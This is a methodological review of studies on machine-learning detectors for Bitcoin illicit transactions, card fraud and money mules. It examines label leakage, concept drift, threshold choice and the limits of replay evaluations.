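Elliptic labelled 46,564 of the 203,769 transactions, 4,545 of them as illicit. The label depends on who sent the money. A transaction counts as illicit if Elliptic had traced the sending addresses to a scam, a ransomware group or another criminal operation, even if it was an ordinary purchase. Transactions sent by exchanges, miners and similar businesses count as legitimate. Elliptic based the labels partly on rules of thumb. For example, exchanges often combine coins from many addresses in one transaction, which criminals tend to avoid because it makes them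 easier to trace. The number of inputs to a transaction is also one of the features, so a detector may score well partly by learning Elliptic's rules.

Most studies train on steps 1 to 34, where 11.6% of the labelled transactions are illicit, and test on steps 35 to 49, where 6.5% are. At step 43, a dark market (a website for illegal trade) suddenly closed. Weber and colleagues do not name it, but step 43 falls in mid-July 2017, and police announced that month that they had closed AlphaBay, then the largest dark market.

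In the 2019 tests, a random forest did best, with an F1 of 0.788, a precision of 96% and a recall of 67%. A basic graph network reached an F1 of 0.628, and a version that also fed the original features directly to its output layer reached 0.705. Logistic regression scored 0.481. All the models did badly after the market closed. Even a random forest that Weber and colleagues retrained after every step, using all the labels up to that point, could not reliably detect new illicit transactions.

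### Random and time-ordered splits

Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, compared a random split with the usual time-ordered one.

| Model | Measure | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | PR-AUC | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression | ROC-AUC | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| XGBoost | PR-AUC | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost | ROC-AUC | 1.00 | 0.94 |

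Lower prevalence in the later steps explains only part of the fall in PR-AUC. If the ROC curves had stayed the same, the drop in prevalence from 9.8% to 6.5% would have left logistic regression with a PR-AUC of at least 0.68 and XGBoost with at least 0.96. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on prevalence, fell as well, so both models ranked the later transactions less accurately.

Drift may not account for all of the remaining decline. A random split also causes leakage, because it puts transactions from the same three-hour snapshot, and sometimes from the same criminal operation, into both the training and the test data.

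### The cost of a fixed threshold

Bhatt and Sharma also simulated a firm that retrains its detector regularly. For each time step, they trained a model on the previous ten steps, chose the threshold with the lowest total cost on those ten steps, and applied it to the new step. They set the cost of a missed illicit transaction at either 10 or 25 times that of a false alert. With logistic regression, the total cost averaged 1.97 times that of the best threshold in hindsight when the ratio was 10, and 2.23 times when it was 25.

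Some gap would appear even without drift, because a threshold chosen in hindsight can never cost more than one chosen in advance. In a time step with only three illicit transactions, the hindsight threshold fits the scores of those three, including their random variation. Bhatt and Sharma report confidence intervals for the gap that exclude zero, but because the gap cannot be negative, the intervals would probably exclude zero even without drift. Repeating the experiment with the transactions shuffled across time steps would have shown how much of the gap is due to chance.

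They argue that the best threshold moves because prevalence and the distribution of scores change. For calibrated scores, it would stay at 0.091 for a cost ratio of 10 and 0.038 for a ratio of 25. In the time-ordered test, the thresholds that minimised cost on the training data at these two ratios were 0.195 and 0.082 for logistic regression, and 0.490 and 0.379 for XGBoost. The scores were therefore probably not well calibrated, and a firm that kept them calibrated would not need to keep moving its threshold.

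XGBoost's thresholds are probably high because they were chosen on the training cases. A powerful model can separate these almost perfectly, so any threshold between the two classes looks equally good. The classes overlap in new cases, and a threshold of 0.379 can then miss many illicit transactions that a lower one would catch. This may be why XGBoost's cost was almost as high as logistic regression's in the time-ordered test at a ratio of 25 (7,521 against 7,579), although XGBoost ranked transactions far better. Bhatt and Sharma take the similar costs as evidence that a better model does not solve the problem.

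They are also wrong that the best threshold falls when illicit transactions become rarer. On uncorrected scores, it should rise. Their results do not link low prevalence to large gaps either. At a cost ratio of 10, cost averaged 1.64 times the hindsight optimum in the third of time steps with the lowest prevalence and about 2.1 times in the rest. In a regression, the level of prevalence had no significant effect, and there was only weak evidence that changes in prevalence matter.

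Choosing a new threshold on the latest two to seven steps did not close the gap. At a cost ratio of 10, the average cost went from 202 to between 197 and 222, depending on the number of steps. At a ratio of 25, it rose from 360 to between 369 and 443. Two steps gave the worst results, as expected when a few illicit transactions determine the threshold. However, the model had apparently trained on these steps, so the new thresholds have the same weakness as the old ones. Bhatt and Sharma did not test the more direct remedy of recalibrating the scores on recent cases kept out of training.

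### Graph networks and the claim of prior shift

In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) retested graph networks on the time-ordered split, excluding all test-period transactions from training. The table gives F1 for the illicit class.

| Model | Uses payment links directly | F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Random forest | No | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.78 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.69 |
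| Graph attention network (GAT) | Yes | 0.61 |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.53 |
| Graph convolutional network (GCN) | Yes | 0.50 |

The random forest outperformed the neural networks, even though they had an unfair advantage because Maganti used their F1 on the test data to decide when to stop training. The forest was already ahead in 2019, when its F1 was 0.788, but Maganti gives that figure as 0.64 and presents the new result as reversing a consensus in favour of graph networks.

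In another test, GraphSAGE scored higher with randomly shuffled links between transactions (F1 0.380) than with the real links (0.290) or no links (0.316). Maganti concludes that the real links do harm. But 0.290 is far below GraphSAGE's 0.689 in the main comparison and close to the 0.294 it scored when Maganti included the test-period transactions during training, so the shuffling test probably used that set-up. Maganti attributes the low score to links between training and test transactions, but no link connects two time steps. The cause must be something else, perhaps that the network rescales its internal values using averages over all the transactions it is given.

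When Maganti kept the test period out of training, the real links helped slightly. A random forest given the values from GraphSAGE's last hidden layer reached an F1 of 0.684, compared with 0.649 when the values came from an otherwise identical network that ignored the links.

All the models performed far worse after time step 42. Maganti attributes this to prior shift, a change in the proportion of transactions that are illicit. But recall fell sharply, and prior shift alone cannot cause such a fall at a fixed threshold.

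| Time step | Illicit share of labelled transactions | GraphSAGE's recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 35 | 13.6% | 83% |
| 38 | 14.7% | 58% |
| 42 | 11.1% | 36% |
| 43 | 1.8% | 6% |
| 46 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 49 | 11.8% | 4% |

By step 49, illicit transactions were as common as in the training data, but GraphSAGE caught only 4% of them, so the illicit transactions themselves must have changed. Recall had already been falling before the market closed. These figures are approximate, because Maganti's counts for the individual steps add up to about 2,000 fewer transactions than the test set contains. They also seem to come from the weaker set-up, though Maganti reports that the forest's performance collapsed at the same point.

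A different threshold would not have made GraphSAGE perform well in steps 43 to 49. Its average precision in those steps, a measure similar to PR-AUC, was 0.031. A random ranking would score about 0.037, which is the prevalence in those steps.

Maganti argues that only prevalence changed, and shows as evidence that the transactions' features were no further from the training data after step 42 than before it. But more than 96% of the labelled transactions after step 42 were legitimate, so even a complete change in the illicit ones would barely affect this measure.

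Maganti recommends retraining on recent labels, but Weber and colleagues had already tried this without success. One likely reason it failed is that steps 43 to 46 contain only about 39 labelled illicit transactions in total. The old kinds of crime had largely disappeared, and there were too few examples of the new ones to learn from.

### Features that contain the future

Elliptic did not disclose what most of its features mean. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, matched the data to the public blockchain, worked out the meaning of 151 of the 166 features and reproduced their values exactly. They found that only 21 of the 94 "local" features describe the transaction itself. The other 73 summarise the addresses that sent or received the money, including how much each had received and spent, its balance and how long it had been active. Elliptic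 calculated these summaries only once, more than a year and a half after the last transaction in the data.

Suppose a scam's address sends one payment in February 2016 and another in June 2017. The features of both payments include what the address did up to 2019, information that was not available when either payment was made. Both payments also have the same sender totals, and the same label because labels depend on the sender. A random forest trained on the first payment can identify the address in the second from these totals, without learning anything about how scams behave.

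Elliptic also standardised the features using averages over the whole period, but this seems to matter little. When Maganti recalculated the averages from the training period alone, the forest's F1 changed by only 0.003. Šafář and colleagues did not measure how much the address totals inflate F1. Elliptic's licence prevents them from publishing corrected data, so they released a tool that others can use to build their own.

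The audit weakens both earlier re-analyses, which used the original features. The address totals use information that was not available at the time of the transaction, although Bhatt and Sharma state that no feature does. Leakage therefore still affects their time-ordered results and the F1 of 0.82 for Maganti's forest. It also makes the forest's lead over the graph networks less certain. Local features account for 82% of the forest's feature importance, and most local features are address totals, so the forest may have scored higher partly because it exploits the leak better.

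*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) added features calculated only from earlier payments. A forest model that used both these and Elliptic's original features had an average precision of about 0.54. According to Liang and colleagues, the new features scored only 0.05 alone and did not improve results when added to the original ones. But the original features had an advantage because they contained future information.

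### Elliptic++

Two later data sets build on this work. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024) presents Elliptic2, a data set for classifying groups of connected addresses. *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* (Elmougy and Liu, 2023) uses the original transactions to create Elliptic++, which labels single addresses. It has 55 features for each of about 265,000 labelled addresses, 5.4% of which are illicit. Elmougy and Liu's random forest reached an F1 of 0.845, but they split the addresses by position in the file rather than by date.

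Liang and colleagues recalculated the features from the blockchain and repeated the test in stages.

| Split | Features | Logistic regression F1 | Random forest F1 | Random forest precision | Random forest recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| By position in the file | Original | 0.110 | 0.846 | 92% | 79% |
| Time-ordered | Original | 0.288 | 0.257 | 38% | 20% |
| Time-ordered | Without later transactions | 0.285 | 0.291 | 41% | 23% |

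The forest's F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.291, entirely because of the time-ordered split. Prevalence was almost the same in both periods. Removing later transactions changed the features of only 1.45% of the training addresses, and F1 then rose slightly, within the variation between runs. Leaky features may still do harm in the original Elliptic data, where nearly every transaction contains information from the future.

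Dates among the features may explain part of the fall. Four features record when an address first appeared, last appeared, first sent money and first received it. Because each snapshot covers less than three hours, these dates reveal which snapshot an address belongs to. With the original split, a forest could learn that most addresses from a particular hour were illicit. That would not help it classify addresses from a later period, because all the dates would be new.

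Even so, the F1 of 0.291 may understate how well a random forest can perform. Liang and colleagues kept the default threshold of 0.5, but if the scores are calibrated and the best achievable F1 is about 0.3, the best threshold is about 0.15. Logistic regression's improvement also looks like a threshold effect, because its recall rose from 6% to 52% while its precision fell from 50% to 20%. However, the test was too easy in one respect, because each test address's features covered all its activity up to the end of the test period, which is more than a firm screening a new address would know.

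### Drift and leakage in the measured decline

None of these studies fully separates drift from leakage. On Elliptic++, the time-ordered split lowered the forest's F1 by 0.59, and cleaner features lowered it no further. For logistic regression on the original transactions, lower prevalence explains at most 0.09 of the 0.41 fall in PR-AUC. The rest of the fall in each case mixes the effects of drift and leakage. A model tested on a random split has been trained on recent examples, so it is up to date, but its training data may also include other transactions by the same criminals. A time-ordered split removes the recent examples and much of this overlap.

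Researchers could separate the effect of recognising known criminals from the effect of drift by splitting the data at random while keeping transactions that share an address on the same side of the split. The drop in score compared with an ordinary random split would measure how much of the score came from recognising known criminals. Any further drop on a time-ordered split, again with no address on both sides, would measure drift.

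The collapse at step 43 is the clearest evidence of drift, because the features and the method of testing were the same before and after. About a quarter of the illicit test transactions come from after step 42. If the 2019 forest caught none of them, its overall recall of 67% implies that it caught nearly 90% of the earlier ones. But leakage may have contributed to the collapse, because a forest that had mainly learned to recognise the addresses of one market would lose that ability when the market closed. The detectors clearly failed after the closure, but the results do not show how well they would have worked before it without the leaked information.

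### Anomaly detection and active learning

Anomaly detectors did poorly on the time-ordered test, although they do not depend on old labels and so might seem better suited to new kinds of crime. Lorenz, Silva and colleagues (2020) tried seven of them in *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain*. The best was local outlier factor, which looks for transactions in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, and its highest F1 was 0.19. When each detector flagged 20% of the transactions, the other six did worse than random flagging. At that rate, an isolation forest had an F1 of 0.01, which means it caught only about 2% of the illicit transactions, whereas random flagging would catch 20%.

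Most anomaly detectors therefore score illicit transactions in these data as more ordinary than legitimate ones. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this is because criminals imitate normal behaviour. Another possible reason is that many of the outliers are exchanges, which make unusually large and complicated transactions.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model selects the cases for investigators to label next. They started with no labels and added 50 at a time. Once the labelled cases included an illicit one, the model usually selected the cases with the least certain predictions, those with scores closest to 0.5. A random forest reached an F1 of 0.82 with 1,500 labels, 5% of those available, and 0.83 with all of them.

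Labelling transactions at random worked nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.78 after 1,500 labels and 0.76 after 500. At a prevalence of 11.6%, 500 random transactions include about 58 illicit ones. At a bank where one transaction in 1,000 is illicit, 500 random transactions would have a 61% chance of including none. When Lorenz and colleagues removed illicit transactions to lower the prevalence to 2% and then 0.5%, the advantage of active learning over random labelling grew. Their results may still be too optimistic for a bank, because they used the leaky features and every label arrived at once.

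### Why 10% prevalence limits the lessons for banks

About 10% of the labelled transactions are illicit, but this share depends on which senders Elliptic could identify, so it is not the rate of crime in Bitcoin. Most tests leave out the 77% of transactions that have no label. A detector in live use would have to score those too, and they may be harder to classify.

High prevalence also makes precision higher than it would be at a bank. The 2019 forest's precision of 96% and recall of 67% imply a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. At a bank where 0.1% of transactions are illicit, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 24%. The detectors failed in steps 43 to 46, where about 1% of the labelled transactions were illicit. That share is closer to a bank's than the share in the training data is, but it is still ten times the 0.1% in this example.

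## Studies of banks' and card companies' own records

Fraud appears in banks' and card companies' records at closer to its real rate than illicit transactions do in the Elliptic data. Researchers can also test a new detector on these records without affecting any customer. They train it on older payments, have it score later ones in date order, and compare its alerts with the labels the firm eventually obtained. Outsiders can rarely repeat such tests because the records are confidential.

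### Separate models for quick and late labels

A card company gets quick labels from its investigators for a few suspicious payments and late labels for all the others. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, proposed training a separate model on each kind of label. The investigators' labels are recent but cover only payments that the detector flagged. The late labels cover every kind of payment, but they may be out of date, and there are so many of them that the investigators' labels have little influence on a single model trained on both.

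In their 2017 paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, one of whom worked at Worldline, tested this method on two data sets with a total of 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders. The first has 21.8 million payments from September 2013 to January 2014, 0.19% of them fraudulent. The public card-fraud data come from this set. The second has 54.8 million payments from August 2014 to May 2015, 0.24% of them fraudulent.

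The main experiment repeated these steps for each day in the records:

1. The detector scores the day's payments, and investigators check the 100 cards with the riskiest ones.
2. The researchers reveal the labels of those cards' recent payments, as if investigators had phoned the cardholders.
3. They also reveal the labels of all payments made seven days earlier.
4. They train one random forest on the last 15 days of investigators' labels and another on the latest eight days of late labels.
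5. The next day, each payment's score is the average of the two forests' scores.

Each tree is trained on the frauds and a random sample of genuine payments. Like any undersampling, this inflates the scores, but the company only needs a ranking to choose 100 cards.

The table shows the results for 2014–15, including those of an ideal model that learns from the correct labels of all payments in the previous seven days. No company could have all those labels so soon.

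| Labels used for training | Precision, counting payments | Precision, counting cards | ROC-AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both kinds, in separate models | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| All labels from the last seven days (ideal) | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Both kinds, in one model | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

With separate models, investigators would have found 37 fraudulent cards in every 100 they checked, compared with 25 for a single model. In the 2013 data, the figures were 35 and 22. Precision is higher for payments than for cards because several of the riskiest payments often come from the same stolen card.

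ROC-AUC would have been a poor basis for choosing a detector. The model trained only on late labels had the same ROC-AUC as the combined method but found a third fewer fraudulent cards. The model trained only on investigators' labels had the lowest ROC-AUC but the second-highest precision. It was trained on few ordinary payments and ranked them poorly, which lowered its ROC-AUC, but investigators never look at that part of the ranking.

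It is less clear how much the late labels add. In a second comparison, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replaced the late-label forest with a group of forests, each trained on one day's payments. The combined method then found 39 fraudulent cards per 100 checks. The model trained only on investigators' labels found 36, up from 32 in the first comparison, although it was apparently the same model both times. That unexplained difference of four cards is about as large as the benefit of adding the late labels, which was five cards in the first comparison and three in the second.

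The replay may exaggerate the value of investigators' labels. In practice, a company blocks a card as soon as it confirms a fraud, but the replay data included later frauds on that card because removing them would have left fewer frauds to study. A model that learned from a fraud on Monday could therefore get credit for detecting another on the same card on Tuesday. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed the card number from the features to limit this problem, but the remaining features describe the cardholder's habits and might still identify the card.

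The replay also simplifies by treating the late labels as complete after seven days, which probably favours them. Many disputes arrive later, so real late labels would miss more fraud.

Investigators' labels are also a biased sample, because they come from the riskiest payments. A standard correction, importance weighting, gives more weight to training cases that were unlikely to be selected. With it, card precision fell from 32% to 26% in the 2014–15 data and from 32% to 25% in the 2013 data. The correction gives the least weight to the payments that look most like fraud, which are the most important ones to rank correctly. However, the weighted model also used a different type of random forest, which may account for part of the decline.

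The same correction worked when the researchers chose the labelled payments at random from those above €500. Selection then depended only on the amount, a recorded feature, and not on the detector's estimate of risk.

### How quickly labels lose their value

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a label delay of 15 days and added a model that they trained only once, at the start. The table shows how many fraudulent cards each model found per 100 checks.

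| Model | 2013 data | 2014–15 data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retrained daily on the last 15 days, with all labels known (ideal) | 27 | 31 |
| Retrained daily on labels at least 15 days old | 24 | 24 |
| Never updated | 20 | 23 |

The researchers conclude that drift seriously affects card payments. (They write that the frozen model outperformed the updated one, but their figures show the opposite.) Yet over almost ten months in 2014–15, a model retrained daily on labels that arrived late found only one more fraudulent card per 100 checks than a model that was never retrained. With immediate labels, it would have found another seven.

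If drift were gradual, the frozen model would instead fall further and further behind. Most of the value of new labels seems to come from information that is useful for less than 15 days. This information could come from short waves of similar attacks, or from repeated frauds on the same cards, which the company would have blocked. If it comes from waves of attacks, getting some labels within a day matters more than retraining often on old ones.

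The combined method also lost less precision after sudden changes. The researchers made ten artificial streams, each joining payments from two non-consecutive months. After the join, card precision fell by 7.7% in relative terms with the combined method and by 12.5% with late labels alone.

Precision also depended heavily on how much fraud there was. All the models did best in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and poorly in October 2014, the month with the fewest. A company that monitors only the precision of its alerts could therefore mistake a rise in fraud for an improvement in its detector.

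To allow for days with few frauds, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also divided the number of fraudulent cards found by the largest number that investigators could have found that day. On this measure, the combined method scored 0.40 in the 2013 data when investigators checked 100 cards a day and 0.48 when they checked 300. They present this as evidence that more labels produce a better detector, but on any day with fewer fraudulent cards than checks, the measure equals recall, which rises with the number of checks even if the detector does not improve. A company deciding whether to hire more investigators would need to know how many extra frauds they would find with the detector unchanged, and how many more the additional labels would help them find.

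### Checking uncertain payments and adding anomaly scores

Checking some payments that a detector is unsure about might teach it more, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reject this as impractical because each such check takes the place of a more suspicious payment. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), whose team also included a Worldline researcher, compared several ways of choosing which payments to label given this trade-off. At the 37% precision in the earlier experiment, using ten of the day's 100 checks on uncertain payments would mean missing at most about four fraudulent cards a day, and probably fewer, because the ten least suspicious cards are less likely than average to be fraudulent. The benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on what the detector learns from those ten checks.

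In his doctoral thesis, Carcillo (2018) recommends countering the bias in investigators' labels with a semi-supervised method, which learns from both labelled and unlabelled payments. Because fraud is rare, a model can treat a random sample of unlabelled payments as genuine and make few mistakes. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 contains about two frauds. Those few mistakes could still matter if they all involve a new type of fraud.

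Anomaly scores are another way to use unlabelled payments. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2019) calculated how unusual each payment was at several levels of detail and combined these scores with a supervised model. A €300 purchase might be ordinary among all payments but very unusual for a particular card. The combination improved detection on real card data. A supervised model can learn from the labels when an unusual payment is suspicious, whereas the anomaly detectors in the Bitcoin tests worked alone, and most did worse than chance.

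Tax and colleagues report that supervised models often beat pure anomaly detection in industry, especially on attacks that had already begun when the firm trained the model. Anomaly scores are therefore most likely to help with new attacks, which have no labels yet. An average over a whole test period would hardly reflect that benefit if most of the frauds were of familiar kinds.

### Changes from day to day in Belgian card payments

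Some changes in card payments are recurring and predictable. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) studied payments that Belgian cardholders made in shops between March and May 2015. For every pair of the 92 days, they trained a random forest to tell which day a payment came from, using 20,000 payments from each day, then tested it on another 5,000 from each. If the forest could not tell two days apart, people had shopped in much the same way on both.

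The days fell into four groups, which closely matched the calendar: working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and weekdays in the Easter school holidays. The day before Labour Day (a Thursday) and the day before Ascension Day (a Wednesday) fell into the same group as the Fridays and Saturdays.

These differences mostly reflect legitimate customers, who make nearly all the payments, so they are little evidence of whether fraudsters changed their methods. A label-free drift detector that compared each Sunday with the Friday before could raise an alarm every week. A bank can avoid these alarms by comparing Sundays with earlier Sundays, though it needs several years of records to do the same for Easter.

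Lucas and colleagues then gave a fraud detector the type of day as an extra feature. They trained it on one week of payments, left a week for labels to arrive, and tested it on the week after that. Across five such tests, the average PR-AUC was 0.204 with the feature and 0.199 without it. The feature lowered PR-AUC in two of the five tests, and PR-AUC without it ranged from 0.131 to 0.288, so the average gain could easily be due to chance.

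The training period was also too short for the feature to help much. Two of the test weeks consisted mainly of school-holiday weekdays, but the corresponding training weeks contained none, so the model could not learn how fraud differs on those days. Lucas and colleagues warn that the gain might disappear with better features, such as summaries of a cardholder's past spending. In a dissertation using 46 million Belgian card payments from the same three months, Lucas developed such features from the timing and amounts of successive payments, for both cardholders and merchants.

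### Suspicious transactions at DNB

*Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) used records from DNB, Norway's largest bank. Rules at DNB generate alerts. Staff dismiss most of these after a brief check and combine the rest into cases, which experienced investigators examine before deciding whether to report them to the authorities. The researchers built a model to predict which transactions the bank would report.

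The researchers trained XGBoost on transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on the following six months. They kept only one alerted transaction from each case to limit duplication.

| What happened to the transaction | Training | Test |
|---|---:|---:|
| No alert (random sample) | 13,782 | 2,410 |
| Alert dismissed after a brief check | 12,746 | 2,186 |
| Full investigation, not reported | 1,036 | 224 |
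| Reported to the authorities | 603 | 147 |

The first three groups all served as legitimate examples. Many earlier studies had used only randomly chosen customers for this purpose, so Jullum and colleagues tested the effect of leaving one of the groups out of a model's training data while keeping the training sets the same size.

| Training data | ROC-AUC, all test cases | ROC-AUC, alerts only | Share of test cases to review to find 95% of reports |
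|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All groups | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% |
| Without unreported alerts and cases | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% |
| Without transactions that had no alert | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% |

Leaving out the unreported alerts and cases lowered ROC-AUC the most. For example, a bank's rules might flag large transfers abroad, and investigators might report those from new companies but clear those from established exporters. A model trained only on reported transfers and ordinary shopping can learn that large foreign transfers are suspicious, but not how to tell the new companies from the exporters, which is the distinction investigators have to make.

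The damage to the probabilities was much greater. On alerted transactions, the Brier score rose from 0.047 to 0.655, about what a model would get by giving every unreported alert a probability of 80% or more. The bank reported fewer than 6% of the alerted transactions in the test data. Banks that do not store dismissed alerts, because they see no further use for them, therefore lose some of their most useful training data.

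Including transactions without an alert did not affect how well the model ranked existing alerts. It helped only when the model also had to score transactions that the rules had not flagged.

Jullum and colleagues calculate that the model would cut reviews by 36% if the bank accepted finding only 95% of the transactions it now reports, and by 51% if it accepted 80%. Both figures depend on the test data, in which almost half the transactions had no alert. At a real bank, such transactions vastly outnumber alerts. If the data had included a million transactions without alerts instead of 2,410, the rules would still have produced 2,557 alerts, but a model that flagged 1% of the million would have added 10,000 reviews. The researchers expect slightly better results with realistic proportions because the model would flag a smaller share of all transactions, but the share that the rules flag would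 fall much further.

The evidence is stronger if the bank uses the model only to filter its existing alerts. At 95% recall, the model flagged about 1,565 of the test transactions, some of which may have had no alert. Staff would review at most 1,565 of the 2,557 alerts, at least 39% fewer, and miss about seven of the 147 reports. The share of reviewed alerts that led to a report would rise from 5.7% to at least 8.9%. Results in live use could be slightly worse, because the researchers set the threshold using the test outcomes.

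Like any model trained on a bank's reports, this filter learns to predict the bank's decisions. Its features also include how often the sender and receiver had previously led to alerts, cases and reports. It may therefore rate customers as suspicious partly because DNB has suspected them before, and give low scores to launderers the bank has never noticed.

### What a replay cannot show

A replay can test a detector only on cases with a recorded outcome. Card fraud suits this method fairly well, because victims report many frauds that no investigator checked. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could therefore work out what investigators would have found if they had checked the cards flagged by a different model. Laundering usually has no such second source, so a replay of DNB's records favours models that give similar results to the bank's old rules.

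Payments that a firm blocked are also missing from the data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had records only of payments that passed the blocking rules, so they could not test whether a model could replace those rules.

A control group of randomly approved payments would fill this gap. Tax and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, approving mainly suspicious payments where the expected loss is small or the model is especially uncertain. A firm would risk far less by approving a doubtful €20 purchase than a doubtful €2,000 one. To use such a sample in a replay, the firm would have to record each payment's chance of approval and weight the results accordingly. It would still learn nothing about payments that had no chance of approval.

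The old detector's actions also changed the records. When it caught a stolen card early, the company blocked the card and prevented further fraud, but if it missed the card, the thief may have made several more payments. Historical data can therefore contain long runs of fraudulent payments on cards the old detector missed, and only the first payment on cards it caught. A new detector that finds the long runs will seem to catch many fraudulent payments, although in live use it would stop each run after the first one or two. Counting cards instead of payments reduces this distortion.

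Above all, the criminals in a replay cannot react to the new detector. In live use, a fraudster whose payments are blocked will try variations until one succeeds. According to Tax and colleagues, fraudsters gradually use successful attacks more, and occasionally retry old ones to see whether the firm still catches them. A model trained only on recent payments may miss those old attacks, and a replay would reveal this only if someone retried them during the test period.

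The size of this effect is unknown, because few studies have examined how fraudsters respond to detectors. Suppose a new model catches 30 of every 100 frauds that the old one missed. If the fraudsters behind half of those 30 switch within a month to a method the new model misses, the lasting gain is 15, but the replay will still show 30. A live trial can measure the difference, provided it lasts long enough for fraudsters to adapt.

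## Detectors in live use and what their operators report

Unlike in a replay, in live use investigators check the new detector's own alerts and criminals can react to it. Operators rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the results. One exception is *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the Singapore bank OCBC. It describes a detector at the bank and gives the number of alerts behind its main figures.

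### OCBC's money-mule detector

The detector looks for money mules, customers whose accounts receive money stolen from fraud victims and quickly pass it on. Each week it scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, of which analysts can investigate about 100. It uses LightGBM with 280 features, including the customer's age, the number of accounts they hold, and the ratio of money coming in to money going out over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Zhang and colleagues compare a month of its live alerts with those from the bank's older rules.

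| | Old rules | New detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts in a month | 211 | 302 |
| Yield | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alerts | about 82 | about 33 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The detector found about 140 more mules than the rules and gave analysts about 49 fewer false alerts. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, since the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points for the detector's yield and seven for the rules'.

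Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as "60% incremental adverse detection" but do not say what the 60% is a share of, and their counts imply 109% more confirmed mules. They also write that analysts reviewed 100 of the model's cases a week for four weeks, which makes 400 cases rather than 302.

The comparison was also uncontrolled. Analysts apparently reviewed the rules' alerts before the new detector arrived, and if mules were more common in the later month, any detector's yield would have risen. Analysts also saw the new detector's score and a written explanation with each alert, which may have made them more likely to confirm it. OCBC could test for both effects by mixing the two systems' alerts in one queue and hiding the source and explanation for some alerts.

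A language model writes the explanations from the ten features that contributed most to each score. Zhang and colleagues tried three language models on 20 alerts, and the one they chose averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. All three models sometimes exaggerated a feature's contribution, occasionally tenfold. The bank's three analysts reported that the explanations made alerts easier to assess. But all 20 alerts involved confirmed mules, so the test could not show whether a fluent explanation makes an innocent customer look guilty.

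### How OCBC built its training sample

OCBC's labels are stronger than most in this field. Some come from police orders to seize money in a customer's account, and the rest from analysts who had confirmed or cleared a suspected mule. The labelled data had 1,680 records of mules and only 496 of cleared customers, because people had already selected these cases as suspicious. A model trained on these records alone would have learned little about ordinary customers.

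Zhang and colleagues therefore added unlabelled customers, counting them as legitimate, until there were five legitimate cases for each mule. If that ratio held across the whole sample, they added about 7,900 customers, and roughly 94% of the legitimate examples were people nobody had investigated. They then gave each mule five times the weight of a legitimate case, so the two classes counted equally in training.

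Equal weighting inflates the scores, so Zhang and colleagues corrected them with Platt scaling. Among tested customers who scored at least 0.8, the alert threshold, the scores differed from the share of confirmed mules by about two percentage points on average. Below 0.8, each group of scores contained at most eight labelled cases, too few to test calibration.

The features may leak the label, because they include how many police orders a customer has received and how recent the last one was. If either feature takes into account the order that produced the label, the model's input contains the answer. In live use, some of the model's apparent successes might also be customers whom the police had already identified. Neither feature was among the 15 most influential, though, so these problems probably explain little of the result.

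Age was the most influential feature, and older customers scored higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be easier to recruit as mules, but the same pattern could arise if past investigations had concentrated on older customers. The bank feeds analysts' decisions back into later training data, which could reinforce such a bias. Zhang and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing features linked to age and geography.

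### Missed mules and later drift

Yield covers only the customers whom analysts reviewed. Suppose the detector scored 100,000 different customers during the month. If one in 1,000 of the unflagged customers was a mule, the detector missed about 100 mules and its recall was 73%. If one in 100 was, it missed about 1,000 and its recall was 21%. The yield would be 89% in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 82% from a test on customers observed in December 2025, and conclude that about one mule in five scores below the threshold. The test covered only customers whom somebody had reviewed, so it could not count mules who had never attracted attention as missed. Its precision (91%), recall and ROC-AUC (0.824) suggest that at least two-thirds of these customers were mules.

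Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.8 because it gave the highest F1, 0.86. If the scores had been well calibrated, the best threshold would have been half that F1, or 0.43. Either customers who scored between 0.43 and 0.8 were much less likely to be mules than their scores implied, or the bank's review capacity influenced the choice. In both cases, OCBC cannot add up the scores of customers below the threshold to estimate how many mules it missed.

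Random checks would give better evidence, but slowly. If analysts set aside ten of their 100 weekly reviews for unflagged customers, they would check 520 in a year. They would find about five mules if 1% of those customers were mules, but if only 0.1% were, they would have a 59% chance of finding none. With less work, OCBC could also use the police orders it continues to receive. It could check how the detector scored each customer named in those orders in December and find some of the mules it missed, although only ones the police had caught by other means.

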